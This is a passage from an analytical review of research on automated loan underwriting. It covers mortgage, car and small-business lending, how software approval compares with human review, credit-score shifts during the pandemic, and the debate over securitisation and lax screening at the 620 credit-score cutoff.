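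*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) supports this account. It found that automated systems predicted default more accurately than manual underwriters did, so lenders could approve more applicants through better sorting. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan couldn't check whether this was true of the lenders they studied, because records of which loans went bad are sparse before the late 1990s. Their results show that people borrowed more, but not whether the extra loans were riskier than the old standard allowed.

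Even a rule that is right about each borrower can cause trouble when most lenders adopt it. If one lender allows larger loans, its customers can outbid other buyers, but if all lenders do, buyers bid against each other with borrowed money and prices rise. Neither an underwriter looking at a single file nor a model trained on loans from before the change could detect this. In 2023, software from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the Federal Housing Administration assessed over 80% of the loans in federal records made to people buying a single-family home to live in. The risk therefore remains, because a change to one of these systems can reach a large part of the market almost at once.

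In *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit*, Foote, Loewenstein and Willen (2019) agree that income came to matter less in lending decisions and suggest a link to the new software. But they reject the claim that the new rules affected house prices, because prices in low-income areas didn't grow faster than elsewhere during the 1990s.

That argument works only if the new rules mainly helped people on low incomes. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found larger loans at every income level. If so, prices would have risen in both rich and poor areas, and comparing the two would miss the effect. Their comparison of counties by exposure to Loan Prospector is a more direct test, so their evidence is stronger on whether the rules affected prices at all, though how much of the national boom the rules explain is much less certain.

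### Removing the underwriter

A change in 2016 is a more direct test of what human review contributes, because the software stayed the same. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures lenders against default, often on loans to people who would struggle to borrow elsewhere. Its software, the TOTAL Mortgage Scorecard, uses more than a hundred pieces of information and returns either "accept" or "refer". Files marked "refer" go to a human underwriter, who gathers more documents and makes the decision. This can take several weeks.

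In April 2013 the FHA began to require manual underwriting for every applicant with a credit score below 620 and a debt-to-income ratio above 43%. It dropped the requirement in August 2016, so the software could accept these applicants without a person making the decision, though lenders' staff still had to collect and check documents.

In *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) examined about 700,000 FHA home-purchase loans from the year before the change and the year after. To estimate what would have happened without the change, they used borrowers with scores above 620, whom the requirement had never covered. They scaled the two groups by each group's number of loans with ratios of 35% or less, which the change hardly affected.

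Suppose that, for every 100 of those low-ratio loans, low-score borrowers took out 5 loans at a ratio of 45% before the change and 14 after it, while high-score borrowers went from 12 such loans to 13. Without the change, we would expect low-score borrowers to have also taken out one more, for a total of 6, so the estimated effect of the change is the other 8 loans.

Gao and colleagues added up these differences and found that the change increased the number of loans to low-score borrowers by 10.3%. They repeated the calculation for August 2015, when the requirement was in force throughout, and found no similar jump.

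Some people who would have borrowed anyway also took out larger loans. For every 100 loans that low-score borrowers would have taken out without the change, by the researchers' estimate, there were 8.6 fewer with ratios between 35% and 43% and about 19 more with ratios above 43%. So about 9 of the 19 replaced loans with lower ratios, and about 10 were additional.

Despite this growth, the researchers found no increase in delinquency among comparable loans. They counted a loan as delinquent if the borrower fell more than 90 days behind within two years. About 14% of loans to low-score borrowers with ratios above 43% became delinquent, and after the change this rate didn't rise relative to the rate for higher-score borrowers with similar ratios. The result was the same when they followed the loans for up to five years, and in the counties where unemployment grew most.

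This is hard to reconcile with the idea that underwriters had been picking out the safest applicants. Suppose half the applicants in this group had a 10% risk of delinquency and half had an 18% risk. Skilled underwriters would approve only the first half, and 10% of those loans would become delinquent. If software then approved everyone, the rate would rise to 14%. The estimates can't rule out an increase of up to about two percentage points, but the four-point increase in this example would be well outside the margin of error. Either the underwriters' extra documents added little to what the software already had, or the software's sorting made up for losing them.

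### A riskier pool

The FHA's loans as a whole did become slightly riskier. Gao and colleagues estimated how lending in the year after the change would have looked if the FHA had kept the requirement:

| | Requirement kept (estimate) | Requirement dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Lending to borrowers with scores below 620 | $5.19 billion | $5.99 billion |
| All FHA lending in the sample | $72.61 billion | $73.41 billion |
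| Delinquency, scores below 620 | 12.45% | 12.92% |
| Delinquency, all borrowers | 5.76% | 5.85% |

Overall delinquency rose by 0.09 percentage points, which is 1.61% of the original rate. The introduction to the May 2024 version of the paper mistakenly gives the rise as 1.61 percentage points, which a later version corrects to 1.61%. The extra lending was only 1.1% of the total, so even if every extra loan had gone bad, the overall rate would have risen by only about one percentage point.

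The pool became riskier because it contained more high-ratio loans, even though loans at a given ratio performed no worse than before. For every 100 low-score loans made with the requirement, 110.3 were made without it, and the number of delinquent loans rose from 12.45 to about 14.25. If the additional borrowers accounted for the whole increase, about 17% of them fell seriously behind. Some of the increase came from existing borrowers who took out larger loans, so the true figure is probably closer to the 14% for the high-ratio group as a whole.

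That is more than twice the FHA's average, but the FHA was already insuring loans this risky if an underwriter approved them. Those loans are the fairer comparison, and the newcomers' loans did about as well. By the test of marginal cases, the change didn't clearly lower the standard for this group. It removed an obstacle that had kept out many people who were no riskier than those approved.

Gao and colleagues estimate that the FHA would need to raise its annual insurance premium by 0.0182 percentage points to cover the cost of the extra defaults, or about $36 a year on a $200,000 loan. Safer borrowers would also pay the higher premium, although they gained nothing from the change in underwriting.

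The new loans were also unevenly spread. Lending to low-score borrowers grew by about 11% among white and Hispanic borrowers but by only 1.4% among Black borrowers, which was too little to distinguish from zero. It grew by 13.6% among borrowers with above-median incomes for their area and by 3.8% among the rest. The researchers used a model of borrowers' choices to estimate that approval decisions explain about a third of the racial gap and differences in demand explain the rest. Demand may have differed because some people lacked a deposit or hadn't heard about the change.

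### Why lenders approved more

The growth in lending does not fit the pattern that a shortage of underwriters would predict. If lenders had good applicants but too few underwriters to review them, removing the review should have increased lending most where underwriters were busiest. Gao and colleagues tested this by measuring how fast each lender's applications were growing in each state. Lending to low-score borrowers grew by about 12% where applications were growing more slowly, but by only about 5% where they were growing faster.

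That is evidence against a simple backlog explanation, but it doesn't rule out the time a review takes as a factor. A lender with idle underwriters might still decline to spend weeks on a small, risky loan. Growth in applications is also an imperfect measure of how busy underwriters are, since a lender that expects a busy year can hire in advance.

Some new lenders entered this market after the change, as might be expected if cheaper decisions made lending more attractive. But lenders that made such loans before the change made 81% of them afterwards. Because the number of these loans more than doubled, most of the growth must have come from existing lenders. Those lenders also refused a smaller share of the affected applicants. This result is less exact than the loan counts because public records of refusals didn't include credit scores or debt-to-income ratios, so the researchers had to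 estimate both.

Lenders' fear of the regulator may explain part of the growth. When a lender claimed insurance on a defaulted loan, the FHA could look for mistakes in the underwriting and hold the lender liable. A decision by the FHA's own software was harder to fault. Gao and colleagues reasoned that banks would worry more about this liability than other mortgage lenders did, so banks should have expanded more once the software could approve these loans. Lending to low-score borrowers grew by 16% at banks and by 11% at the other lenders. The difference fits the explanation, but banks differ from other lenders in many other ways.

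In the previous section's model, this would be a fall in L, the lender's own loss from a wrong approval, and should lead the lender to accept weaker applicants. But the applicants it accepted did no worse, so fear of penalties had probably made lenders refuse people whose files justified approval.

Fear alone can't explain the steady delinquency rate. If underwriters had been finding valuable information, bypassing them should have let in riskier borrowers, whatever the lenders' motives. Gao and colleagues conclude that the data already in the software captured the risk well for most borrowers in this market. Human review could still be useful for other borrowers, however. In March 2019 the FHA went back to sending some high-risk applicants to underwriters, especially those with several risk factors, though this had little effect on the volume of low-score, high-ratio loans.

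### Limits inside the software

In July 2017 Fannie Mae removed undisclosed restrictions on some applicants that existed only in its underwriting software, Desktop Underwriter. It had added them because many mortgage applications before the 2008 financial crisis overstated incomes or left out debts, which made it hard to work out how debt-to-income ratios were related to default. By 2017, better data allowed the system to rely on its statistical assessment alone.

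*Mortgage Credit Regulation based on Data Quality* (Rahman, 2024) uses confidential Fannie Mae data to compare approval recommendations before and after the update. Before the update, only about half of applications with debt-to-income ratios above 45% were recommended for approval, a much lower rate than for other applications. Afterwards, their rate rose by about 40% and nearly matched that of other applications.

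Rahman then compared counties by how much their lenders relied on Desktop Underwriter. In a county where lenders relied on it entirely, the update raised the mortgage approval rate by about five percentage points. At lenders' actual level of use, the overall increase was about 2.3 points. Two-year delinquency among the affected loans did not detectably rise relative to loans with lower ratios, even where unemployment grew fastest. As in the FHA study, lenders had apparently been turning away people who could repay.

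The update raised approvals less in counties with more loan officers per applicant, and more in counties where a larger share of lenders let applicants complete the whole process without human help. Loan officers can gather information that the software doesn't have, or underwrite an application by hand after the software turns it down. Applicants like those who benefited from the update elsewhere may therefore already have been getting loans in counties with more loan officers. In this case, letting people overrule the software probably increased approvals.

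The 2016 and 2017 changes took place while the economy was growing and house prices were stable or rising. Counties with rising unemployment are a useful check, but a local downturn in a growing economy is a much milder test than a national collapse in house prices. A borrower who loses a job can usually sell the house and repay the loan if prices have held up. The two studies are good evidence that the new borrowers were no worse than similar existing ones in ordinary times, but weaker evidence about how a larger number of heavily indebted borrowers would fare in a crash.

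In November 2025 Fannie Mae removed another fixed limit, the minimum credit score of 620 for loans that Desktop Underwriter assesses. The system's risk model now sets the minimum. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae, said the change did not alter lending standards.

That could be true even if many people with scores below 620 now get loans, because a credit score, like a debt-to-income ratio, is only one predictor of default. If Fannie Mae keeps the same limit on predicted risk, it is sorting applicants better without changing its threshold. But a fixed minimum score also protects a lender against mistakes in its model, and this model may be least reliable just below the old minimum. Fannie Mae bought few loans there for years, so it had few recent examples to learn from, which is the selective labels problem described earlier. About 12% of the FHA's low-score borrowers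 in 2015–17 fell seriously behind within two years, which gives a rough idea of the risk. Fannie Mae should be able to avoid many such borrowers, but only if its model can distinguish them from safer ones.

A better test of whether lending loosened is to compare borrowers just below 620 with the riskiest borrowers Fannie Mae was already accepting above it. A count of new loans can't answer that question, partly because some of these borrowers would otherwise have gone to the FHA. Two-year delinquency rates for the first of the new loans won't be available until late 2027.

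## What happened when car lenders and small-business lenders automated approval?

Car and small-business lenders have had more freedom than mortgage lenders to choose their underwriting systems, and their results have varied more. At large banks in the 1990s, automated approval of small-business loans was associated with more lending and riskier lending. One car lender became stricter with its riskiest customers after it adopted credit scores. At another, borrowers approved by software defaulted less often than those approved by staff. During the COVID-19 pandemic, however, car loans approved by software went bad more often than those approved by people.

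The results differ largely because the software replaced different things. At some of the banks, it replaced a loan officer's study of the business. At one car lender, it replaced a flat deposit rule that ignored risk, and at the other, underwriters who earned money on every loan they won. The pandemic result came instead from a change in the data that the software relied on.

### Letting the score decide

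Banks used to think small firms were too varied for statistical scoring. Then credit analysts found that an owner's personal credit history predicted well whether the firm would repay. Fair, Isaac and Company began selling a scoring model for small-business loans in 1995. It built the model from more than 5,000 applications to 17 large banks.

In *Credit Scoring and the Availability, Price, and Risk of Small Business Credit* (2002), Berger, Frame and Miller surveyed the largest American banks by telephone about whether and how they used credit scoring. They matched answers from 99 banks to Federal Reserve data on loans made between 1995 and 1997. By 1997, the share of assets in loans under $100,000 was about 37% larger at banks that used scoring than at similar banks that didn't. Interest rates on those loans were about 0.32 percentage points higher, and the banks rated the loans as riskier.

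Berger and colleagues attribute this to "marginal borrowers", firms that get a loan only because the bank uses scoring. Firms that would have borrowed anyway probably pay less, since the bank can assess them more cheaply or more accurately. But marginal borrowers are riskier or harder to assess, so they pay more. Suppose the rate for 100 existing borrowers falls from 9% to 8.8%, while 40 marginal borrowers pay 11%. The average rate rises to about 9.4%, even though every existing borrower pays less.

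The timing fits this account. The scoring banks charged 0.25 percentage points less than other banks in 1995, then 0.08 points more in 1996 and 0.32 points more in 1997. They may have first passed on some savings and then started lending to riskier firms.

These findings don't show that the banks lowered their standards. New borrowers can be riskier than the typical borrower and still meet the old cutoff, as in the earlier example of a lender with better predictions. Berger and colleagues had risk ratings but no records of default, and they couldn't tell which borrowers were marginal. Their estimate for loan volume comes from just 41 banks and is only weakly significant.

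More revealing is the comparison between banks that used scores in different ways. The survey asked whether a bank bought its scoring model from an outside firm, whether it used scores to set loan terms, and whether it used them to approve or reject applicants automatically. Berger and colleagues call a bank that did all three a "rules" bank. A "discretion" bank did none of them: it built its own model and treated the score as one input to a decision that its staff made. The estimated effects after three years of scoring, compared with not scoring at all, were very different:

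| Loans under $100,000 | "Rules" bank | "Discretion" bank |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bank's assets | 106% higher | no clear change |
| Interest rate | 0.37 points higher | 1.99 points higher |
| Bank's own risk ratings | riskier | safer |

Berger and colleagues suggest that rules banks used scores to save money on reviewing applications, while discretion banks used them alongside their existing reviews. Using both costs more, which may explain the much higher interest rates, but it also helps the bank avoid bad risks. Both patterns fit the model described earlier.

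Most banks fell between the two extremes in the table. Of the banks that scored these loans, about 83% bought their model, 53% automated approval and 34% used scores to set terms. The researchers estimated each practice's effect separately and added the effects up. Automated approval alone was associated with riskier loans but not with a clear increase in lending. Banks chose how to use their scores, and a bank that already wanted to make more risky loans had a good reason to automate.

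Loans between $100,000 and $250,000 offer a partial check on that last possibility. Many of the same banks used scores for these loans too, but only one approved or rejected applicants automatically. Scoring these larger loans was associated with slightly lower interest rates, safer ratings and no clear change in volume. If the banks that adopted scoring simply had more appetite for risk, we would expect these loans to be riskier too.

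The cost of review could explain part of the contrast between loan sizes. The smaller loans averaged about $40,000 and the larger ones about $176,000, so an $800 review would use up 2% of a smaller loan but less than 0.5% of a larger one. Removing the review therefore makes many more small loans worthwhile. In that case, cheaper decisions still bring in weaker applicants, but the loan officers' judgment may not be the only reason the larger loans were safer.

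Banks could also have relabelled personal loans to business owners as business loans, which would have made business lending appear to grow. Berger and colleagues checked for this and found that banks that used credit scoring did no less consumer lending than other banks. The version published in 2005 keeps the main results, including the difference between rules and discretion.

### A score in place of a flat deposit

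Scoring had nearly the opposite effect at a company that sold used cars on credit to people with low incomes or poor credit records. Einav, Jenkins and Levin (2009), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending*, report that the average applicant's household earned about $28,000 a year and that about 35% of borrowers defaulted within a year.

Until June 2001 the company didn't look at applicants' credit histories. Sales staff asked about income, work and debts, and every buyer had to put down at least $600. The company then began scoring each applicant with its own algorithm. The minimum deposit stayed at about $600 or fell slightly for safer applicants, and rose to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest. The score also determined how expensive a car the company would finance.

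Einav and colleagues compared the year 2000 with the twelve months from July 2001. Profit rose by about $1,000 per loan, on loans that averaged about $9,000. The gain was similar on loans to high-risk and low-risk borrowers, but it had different causes.

The company made fewer loans to high-risk applicants. Nearly one in four of them bought a car before the change, and fewer than half as many did afterwards. The default rate among those who bought fell from 70% to 62%, and profit per loan rose by about $1,200. Raising the minimum deposit drives away the riskiest applicants first, because buyers who can only just afford the minimum are much worse risks than those who pay more.

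The old policy had probably let in many loans that weren't worth making. Before scoring, the average high-risk loan was only slightly profitable after about $1,000 in selling and collection costs, so the weakest of these loans must have lost money. The company made them because it couldn't tell which applicants were below its break-even point.

Low-risk applicants bought cars and defaulted about as often as before, but they took out larger loans for better cars. Profit on these loans rose by about $1,060. The prices of the cars rose by $1,125 while their cost to the company rose by only $431, so much of the gain came from higher markups. Higher profit for a lender therefore doesn't show that its borrowers are better off, even when they are no more likely to default.

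The study compares two periods, so something other than scoring could have contributed to the results. But advertising, car pricing and sales staff's incentives stayed the same, and the applicants had similar characteristics. The economy was weaker in the second period, which should have hurt profits. When the researchers adjusted for local unemployment and house prices, the estimated gains grew to $1,430 per low-risk loan and $1,277 per high-risk loan.

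Scoring tightened lending at the car company because it added information the staff had never had. A rules bank used its score to avoid the cost of examining an application, while the car company had barely examined credit risk before. The car company's staff still mattered after the change. Profits varied widely between dealerships before scoring, mainly because default rates varied, and there is little evidence that the differences narrowed afterwards.

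### Underwriters paid by the loan

Both of those studies had to allow for differences between banks or between years. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) had a stronger design, because a large American car lender randomly assigned applications to software or to its underwriters. The experiment began around the start of 2013 and covered about 2 million applications from more than 4,000 dealerships. These led to about 140,000 loans.

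After a customer chooses a car, the dealer sends the credit application to the lender and some of its competitors, which bid for the loan. The lender's underwriters used guidelines to place each applicant in a risk tier, and everyone in a tier got the same interest rate. The software put the same kinds of information into an equation to calculate an individual price for each applicant.

Jansen and colleagues report that loans underwritten by the software earned 10.2% more profit than loans underwritten by humans. The human-underwritten loans earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount invested, and the software's earned 2.7 percentage points more. The software's loans were also 6.8% less likely to default, a difference of 1.6 percentage points, although their interest rates averaged 0.44 points higher. Higher rates usually attract riskier borrowers and make loans harder to repay, so the lower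 default rate suggests the software was better at judging risk.

The software's advantage over human underwriters was greatest with difficult applicants, even though a person can consider circumstances that a formula leaves out. Jansen and colleagues found that its lead in profit was 5.3 percentage points among borrowers with low credit scores and heavy debts, but 2.6 points among those with high scores and light debts. Dealers sometimes gave the underwriters extra information to help a customer get a loan, but they were not neutral sources because they wanted to sell cars.

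The underwriters' pay also gave them a reason to approve doubtful loans. Indarte (2021), in a discussion also titled *Rise of the Machines*, reports that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter who offered a lower interest rate was more likely to win the loan and earn the per-contract payment.

The effect of this incentive is clearest around the lender's rule on loan-to-value ratios. This ratio is the size of the loan divided by the value of the car, so a $12,500 loan on a $10,000 car has a ratio of 125%. For high-risk borrowers, any ratio above 125% required an exception and a higher interest rate. An underwriter could more easily win a risky borrower's loan by keeping the ratio at or just below 125%, where the rules still allowed a competitive rate.

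Human-underwritten loans were bunched just below the line. Jansen and colleagues compared the borrowers just below it with the underwriters' other borrowers nearby, then subtracted the same difference for the software's borrowers. By this measure, the underwriters' borrowers just below the line had lower credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies. The underwriters also undercut the software's interest rates by 0.27 percentage points more just below the line than just above it.

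Human-underwritten loans with ratios between 124.5% and 125% were 6.5 percentage points more likely to default within three years than human-underwritten loans with slightly higher or lower ratios. Software-underwritten loans had no such jump. The extra defaults were barely visible in the first year and became clear only after about two years, so a quarterly payment based on performance may have been a weak deterrent.

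The underwriters were following the lender's written rule, and Jansen and colleagues found no sign that they had inflated the cars' values to do it. But they let risky borrowers cluster just inside the limit and charged them too little, so they accepted weaker loans than the rule was meant to allow. In this case, replacing human review with automation raised the standard.

The experiment can't establish how much of the software's advantage came from incentives and how much from better calculation. Indarte points out that complicated loans may also be easier to manipulate, so the underwriters' poor results on them could come from either their incentives or worse calculation. The underwriters were paid mostly to win loans, and they might have done better if they had been paid only for how their loans turned out.

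### The missing approval rates

The experiment doesn't show whether the software or the staff approved more applicants, because the data left out rejected applications, according to an early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020). The software accounted for 50.4% of the loans in that draft and 48.8% in a slightly smaller sample in the published study's appendix. *Human vs. Machine* interprets the roughly even split as a sign that the software approved applicants, or won the bidding, about as often as the staff did.

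However, quite different approval rates can produce equal numbers of loans. Suppose the staff and the software each receive a million applications. The staff approve 40% and win the bidding on 17.5% of those, which produces 70,000 loans. The software approves 50% but charges more, so it wins only 14% of the bidding and also produces 70,000 loans. The lender also began sending more applications to the software towards the end of the period, which makes the loan counts harder to interpret.

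The result is still good evidence of better sorting for the lender, because the software produced a similar number of loans with fewer defaults. But it doesn't show whether the software rejected applicants an underwriter would have approved, or approved applicants an underwriter would have rejected.

*Invisible Primes* (Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael, 2022), a study of the online lender Upstart, did include rejected applicants. Upstart's machine-learning model considers education and job history as well as credit records. The study compared its decisions with those of a more traditional model that Upstart had developed with the federal consumer finance regulator, and estimated that the traditional model would have rejected 60% of the borrowers Upstart approved with credit scores below 640.

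Those people are marginal cases, and they seem to have been reasonable risks. Among Upstart's borrowers with scores below 700, those with lower scores were no more likely to default. Upstart's returns on loans to low-score borrowers weren't lower either, though returns depend on interest rates as well as repayment. Both findings are consistent with better sorting, but one of the three researchers worked for Upstart.

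### When a credit score changes its meaning

A fixed credit-score cutoff keeps a lending standard steady only if a given score continues to indicate the same risk of default. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 700, because borrowers who score 700 have a 4% risk of default and those who score 680 have a 6% risk. A government programme then lets people pause their debt payments without damaging their credit records. Everyone's score rises by 20 points, but nobody is any better able to repay. An applicant who would have scored 680 now scores 700 and gets the loan, with the same 6% risk of default.

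The lender's written cutoff is still 700, but it now accepts a 6% risk of default instead of 4%. If layoffs also raise every borrower's risk by half, the accepted risk becomes 9%. That is more than twice the original 4%, so the lender's evidence threshold has fallen.

Credit scores rose artificially during the pandemic because of government payments and programmes that let people delay repaying debts. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, studied how this affected American car loans made between 2018 and 2022. Lenders that sell bonds backed by car loans must report whether software or a person underwrote each loan. Some lenders automated nearly all of their underwriting, while Nissan's finance company still underwrote more than half of its loans by hand.

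Lenders usually let software approve the easy applications and send the doubtful ones to staff, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be unfair to the underwriters. Khoei therefore looked for credit scores at which a lender suddenly automated more of its decisions, and found them at 720 for Nissan and at 660 and 700 for Volkswagen. Borrowers just above these scores were about 8.5 percentage points more likely to have an automated decision than otherwise similar borrowers just below.

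Before the pandemic, automated and human-underwritten loans around these scores defaulted at similar rates. Khoei estimated that afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely than human-underwritten ones to default within one year, and 14.3 points more likely to default within three years.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years, so an increase of 14.3 points would mean that the borrowers whose treatment depended on the cutoff were several times riskier than the other borrowers around them. Crossing the cutoff changed how the lender decided for only a small share of borrowers, so Khoei's method scales up a small difference in defaults between the two sides of each cutoff score, and any error in that difference grows by the same factor.

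Khoei also compared fully automated lenders with lenders that still used some underwriters, and found a smaller effect. Defaults within three years rose by 2.6 percentage points more at the fully automated lenders, compared with an average default rate of 4.7% in the wider sample. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the value of the car. The fully automated lenders may have differed from the others in ways that mattered during the pandemic, but the effect was in the same direction in both comparisons.

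Loan terms suggest why. After the pandemic began, automated loans were larger and longer than human-underwritten ones, and larger relative to the value of the car. Recorded incomes and employment checks hadn't shifted between the two groups, so a change in applicants doesn't seem to explain the difference. Khoei infers that underwriters tightened their terms because they distrusted the higher credit scores and expected layoffs in certain industries, while the software did not adjust. The data include the terms but not the underwriters' reasons. Automated loans also had higher interest rates, which may have caused some of the extra defaults.

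This result is consistent with the randomised experiment, which took place in a stable economy. Software trained on past loans should do well while new borrowers resemble old ones. If the relationship between borrowers' characteristics and repayment changes, the software can't adjust until enough new borrowers have failed to repay, which takes months or years. In Khoei's data, the gap between automated and human-underwritten loans narrowed again for later loans, as we would expect if lenders had updated their models with repayment records from the pandemic.

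Lenders can act without waiting for those records if they realise a model has become unreliable. Khoei describes research by Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz on online small-business lenders, many of which cut back or stopped lending in March 2020 when they could no longer trust their models. Cutting back protects a lender from bad loans, but it also denies credit to firms that would have repaid.

Sending more applications to underwriters would have been a less drastic response. The car lenders that still had underwriters did some of this, but the share of loans they automated fell by only 2.6 percentage points. Their underwriters had little spare time, and new ones take a long time to train. The fully automated lenders had no underwriters to send applications to.

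## Does automated screening weaken when someone else bears the loss?

A lender can approve a bad loan without losing money on it. It may have sold the loan to a company that pools thousands of loans and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments, a practice called securitisation. If a borrower defaults, the investors take the loss. If the government has guaranteed the loan, it repays the lender. The formula given earlier implies that a lender that bears less of the loss will approve weaker applications, especially once software has removed the cost of processing them.

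Passing on the loss also gives a lender less reason to examine an application closely. Economists call facts that a lender can record and share, such as a credit score, "hard information". "Soft information" is what a loan officer learns but can't easily prove to anyone else, for example that an applicant's job is at risk. Investors see only the hard information, so they pay the same price for a loan whether or not the lender looked for anything more.

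Suppose a tenth of the applicants who look acceptable on paper will default, each default costs the loan's owner $50,000, and a $1,000 review would identify every one of them. If the lender keeps its loans, each review saves it $5,000 on average. If it expects to sell nine loans in ten, a review saves it only $500, which is less than the review costs, so it stops reviewing. Investors may guess this and pay less for all of its loans, but the lender still won't review applicants because it can't prove which ones it checked. This example simplifies the model that *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) uses to explain the American mortgage crisis.

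Lenders securitised less than 30% of American subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) in 1995 and over 80% in 2006, shortly before defaults soared. This makes securitisation an obvious suspect, although it was already common in the wider mortgage market. Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, point out that lenders securitised 65% of all new mortgage lending in 1993 and 68% in 2006.

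### The dispute over a credit score of 620

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) compared borrowers who were nearly identical except in how easily a lender could sell their loans. They argued that investors preferred loans to people with credit scores of at least 620. Someone who scores 621 is hardly a better risk than someone who scores 619, so if their loans turn out differently, the lender probably treated them differently.

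They examined more than a million securitised subprime home-purchase loans made between 2001 and 2006. Among low-documentation loans, where borrowers gave little or no proof of income, about twice as many were just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. The loans just above 620 should have performed slightly better, but more of them defaulted within two years. The difference was between 10% and 25% of the average default rate of about 5%, or between half a percentage point and a little over one point. Interest rates and deposits were similar on both sides of 620.

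Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked applicants less carefully when they expected to sell the loans. Loans with full documentation seemed to support this. Their files already included proof of income and assets, so lenders had less left to find out. The number of these loans also doubled at their own cutoff of 600, but the default rate didn't change significantly there.

However, a sample of only sold loans can't show whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans above 620. If a lender makes twice as many loans above 620 as below it and sells 90% of each group, it also sells twice as many loans above 620.

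Bubb and Kaufman offered a different explanation for the cutoff. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to give a basic review to applicants who scored above 660, a comprehensive one to those between 620 and 660, and a "particularly detailed" one to those below 620. Fannie Mae set similar rules, and both companies built the cutoffs into their underwriting software. An applicant who scored 620 was therefore more likely than one who scored 619 to get an automated approval without an underwriter reading the file. Lenders used the same software for loans they kept, so this was true whoever ended up owning the loan.

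Bubb and Kaufman tested this with records that covered over half of outstanding American mortgages, including loans that lenders had kept. They counted a borrower as in default after falling at least 61 days behind within three years. For loans made between 2003 and 2007, they estimated these changes at the two cutoffs:

| Loan size and credit score | Change in default rate | Change in share of loans sold |
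|---|---|---|
| Within Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's limits, at 620 | up 3.3 points, from 23.2% | down 0.6 points |
| Within the limits, at 660 | up 2.1 points, from 15.3% | down 0.2 points |
| Above the limits, at 620 | up 3.4 points | up 2.0 points, from 80.7% |
| Above the limits, at 660 | up 3.2 points | no significant change |

Defaults clearly rose at each cutoff, but the share of loans sold barely moved. The pattern also continued after the private market for mortgage bonds shrank from $1,146 billion of new bonds in 2006 to $58 billion in 2008. In 2008 and 2009, lenders still made many more loans just above 620 than just below it, and the loans just above defaulted more often.

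Bubb and Kaufman then applied Keys and colleagues' method to loans that lenders had kept. The default rate jumped by 6.5 percentage points at 620. By the original reasoning, this would show that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, one for loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac might buy and one for loans that only private investors would buy. Keys and his co-authors used data on both sold and kept loans and found that securitisation affected screening in the subprime market for low-documentation loans, through both the share of loans sold and how quickly lenders could sell them.

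Bubb and Kaufman had responded to earlier versions of these points. At least 18% of the loans in their main sample had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times, so the markets overlapped. Lenders in that sample took almost exactly the same time to sell loans on either side of 620. Bubb and Kaufman also objected to singling out low-documentation loans, because deciding how much proof to ask for is part of screening, and lenders asked for less proof just above the cutoffs.

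Both sides also used evidence from Georgia's and New Jersey's laws against abusive lending. Keys and colleagues treated the laws as an obstacle to selling loans and found that the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank while the laws were in force. But the laws also restricted risky lending directly, and Bubb and Kaufman found that the share of loans lenders sold did not fall.

Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case about the cutoff. If lenders change how closely they screen applicants at a credit score of 620 for reasons other than loan sales, the jump in defaults there can't measure the effect of those sales. Securitisation could still weaken screening, though. A lender that sells 90% of its loans on both sides of the cutoff has little reason to be careful on either side, and comparing the two sides can't detect that.

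### What the closer look was worth

The two teams disagree about why lenders looked less closely above 620, but they agree that lenders did, and that a larger share of the resulting loans defaulted. Suppose lenders make 100 loans just below 620, of which 5 default, and 200 just above it, of which 12 default. The default rate rises only from 5% to 6%, but the additional 100 loans default at 7%. The closer review below 620 apparently kept out riskier people than those it let through.

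By contrast, comparable loans performed no worse after the Federal Housing Administration dropped manual underwriting for some borrowers in 2016. The economy may partly explain the difference, because Bubb and Kaufman followed many of the loans they studied into the housing crash, when the underwriters' doubts may have mattered more.

A review that catches bad loans may still cost more than it saves. Bubb and Kaufman use this trade-off to explain the jump in defaults. If an investigation costs 2% of the loan and catches half of the defaulters, who repay nothing, it's worthwhile only when at least 4% of applicants would default. A lender minimising its total costs therefore skips the investigation for applicants just safer than that, and about 4% of them default, compared with about 2% of the slightly riskier borrowers who passed an investigation.

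Bubb and Kaufman see the cutoffs as evidence that large loan buyers could control how lenders screened applicants. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac stood to lose money on bad loans, so they used contracts, audits and software to make lenders examine risky applicants more closely. When buyers have this control, there is less risk that lenders will screen carelessly because they can sell the loans.

### When the model depends on the reviewer

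If lenders stop gathering soft information, the statistical models that predict default can fail too. Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to subprime loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders securitised fewer of them, and used it to predict defaults on later loans. For loans made in 2004, the model predicted that about 6% would default within two years, but 13.9% did. For loans made in 2006, its prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low.

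Suppose 100 loan applicants have the same credit score and deposit. Loan officers interview them and turn away 20, of whom 10 would have defaulted. Of the 80 who get loans, 4 default. A model trained on those loans would predict a 5% default rate for applicants with this score and deposit. But 14 would default if the lender dropped the interviews and lent to all 100. The applicants and their recorded data are the same in both cases, but the 5% prediction is accurate only if loan officers still screen out the riskier applicants.

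Rajan and colleagues found other signs that lenders had stopped looking beyond the hard information. Borrowers' credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost half by 2006. The model's errors were also largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, the people a loan officer would have had most to learn about. From 2003, the errors were larger for low-documentation loans than for fully documented ones.

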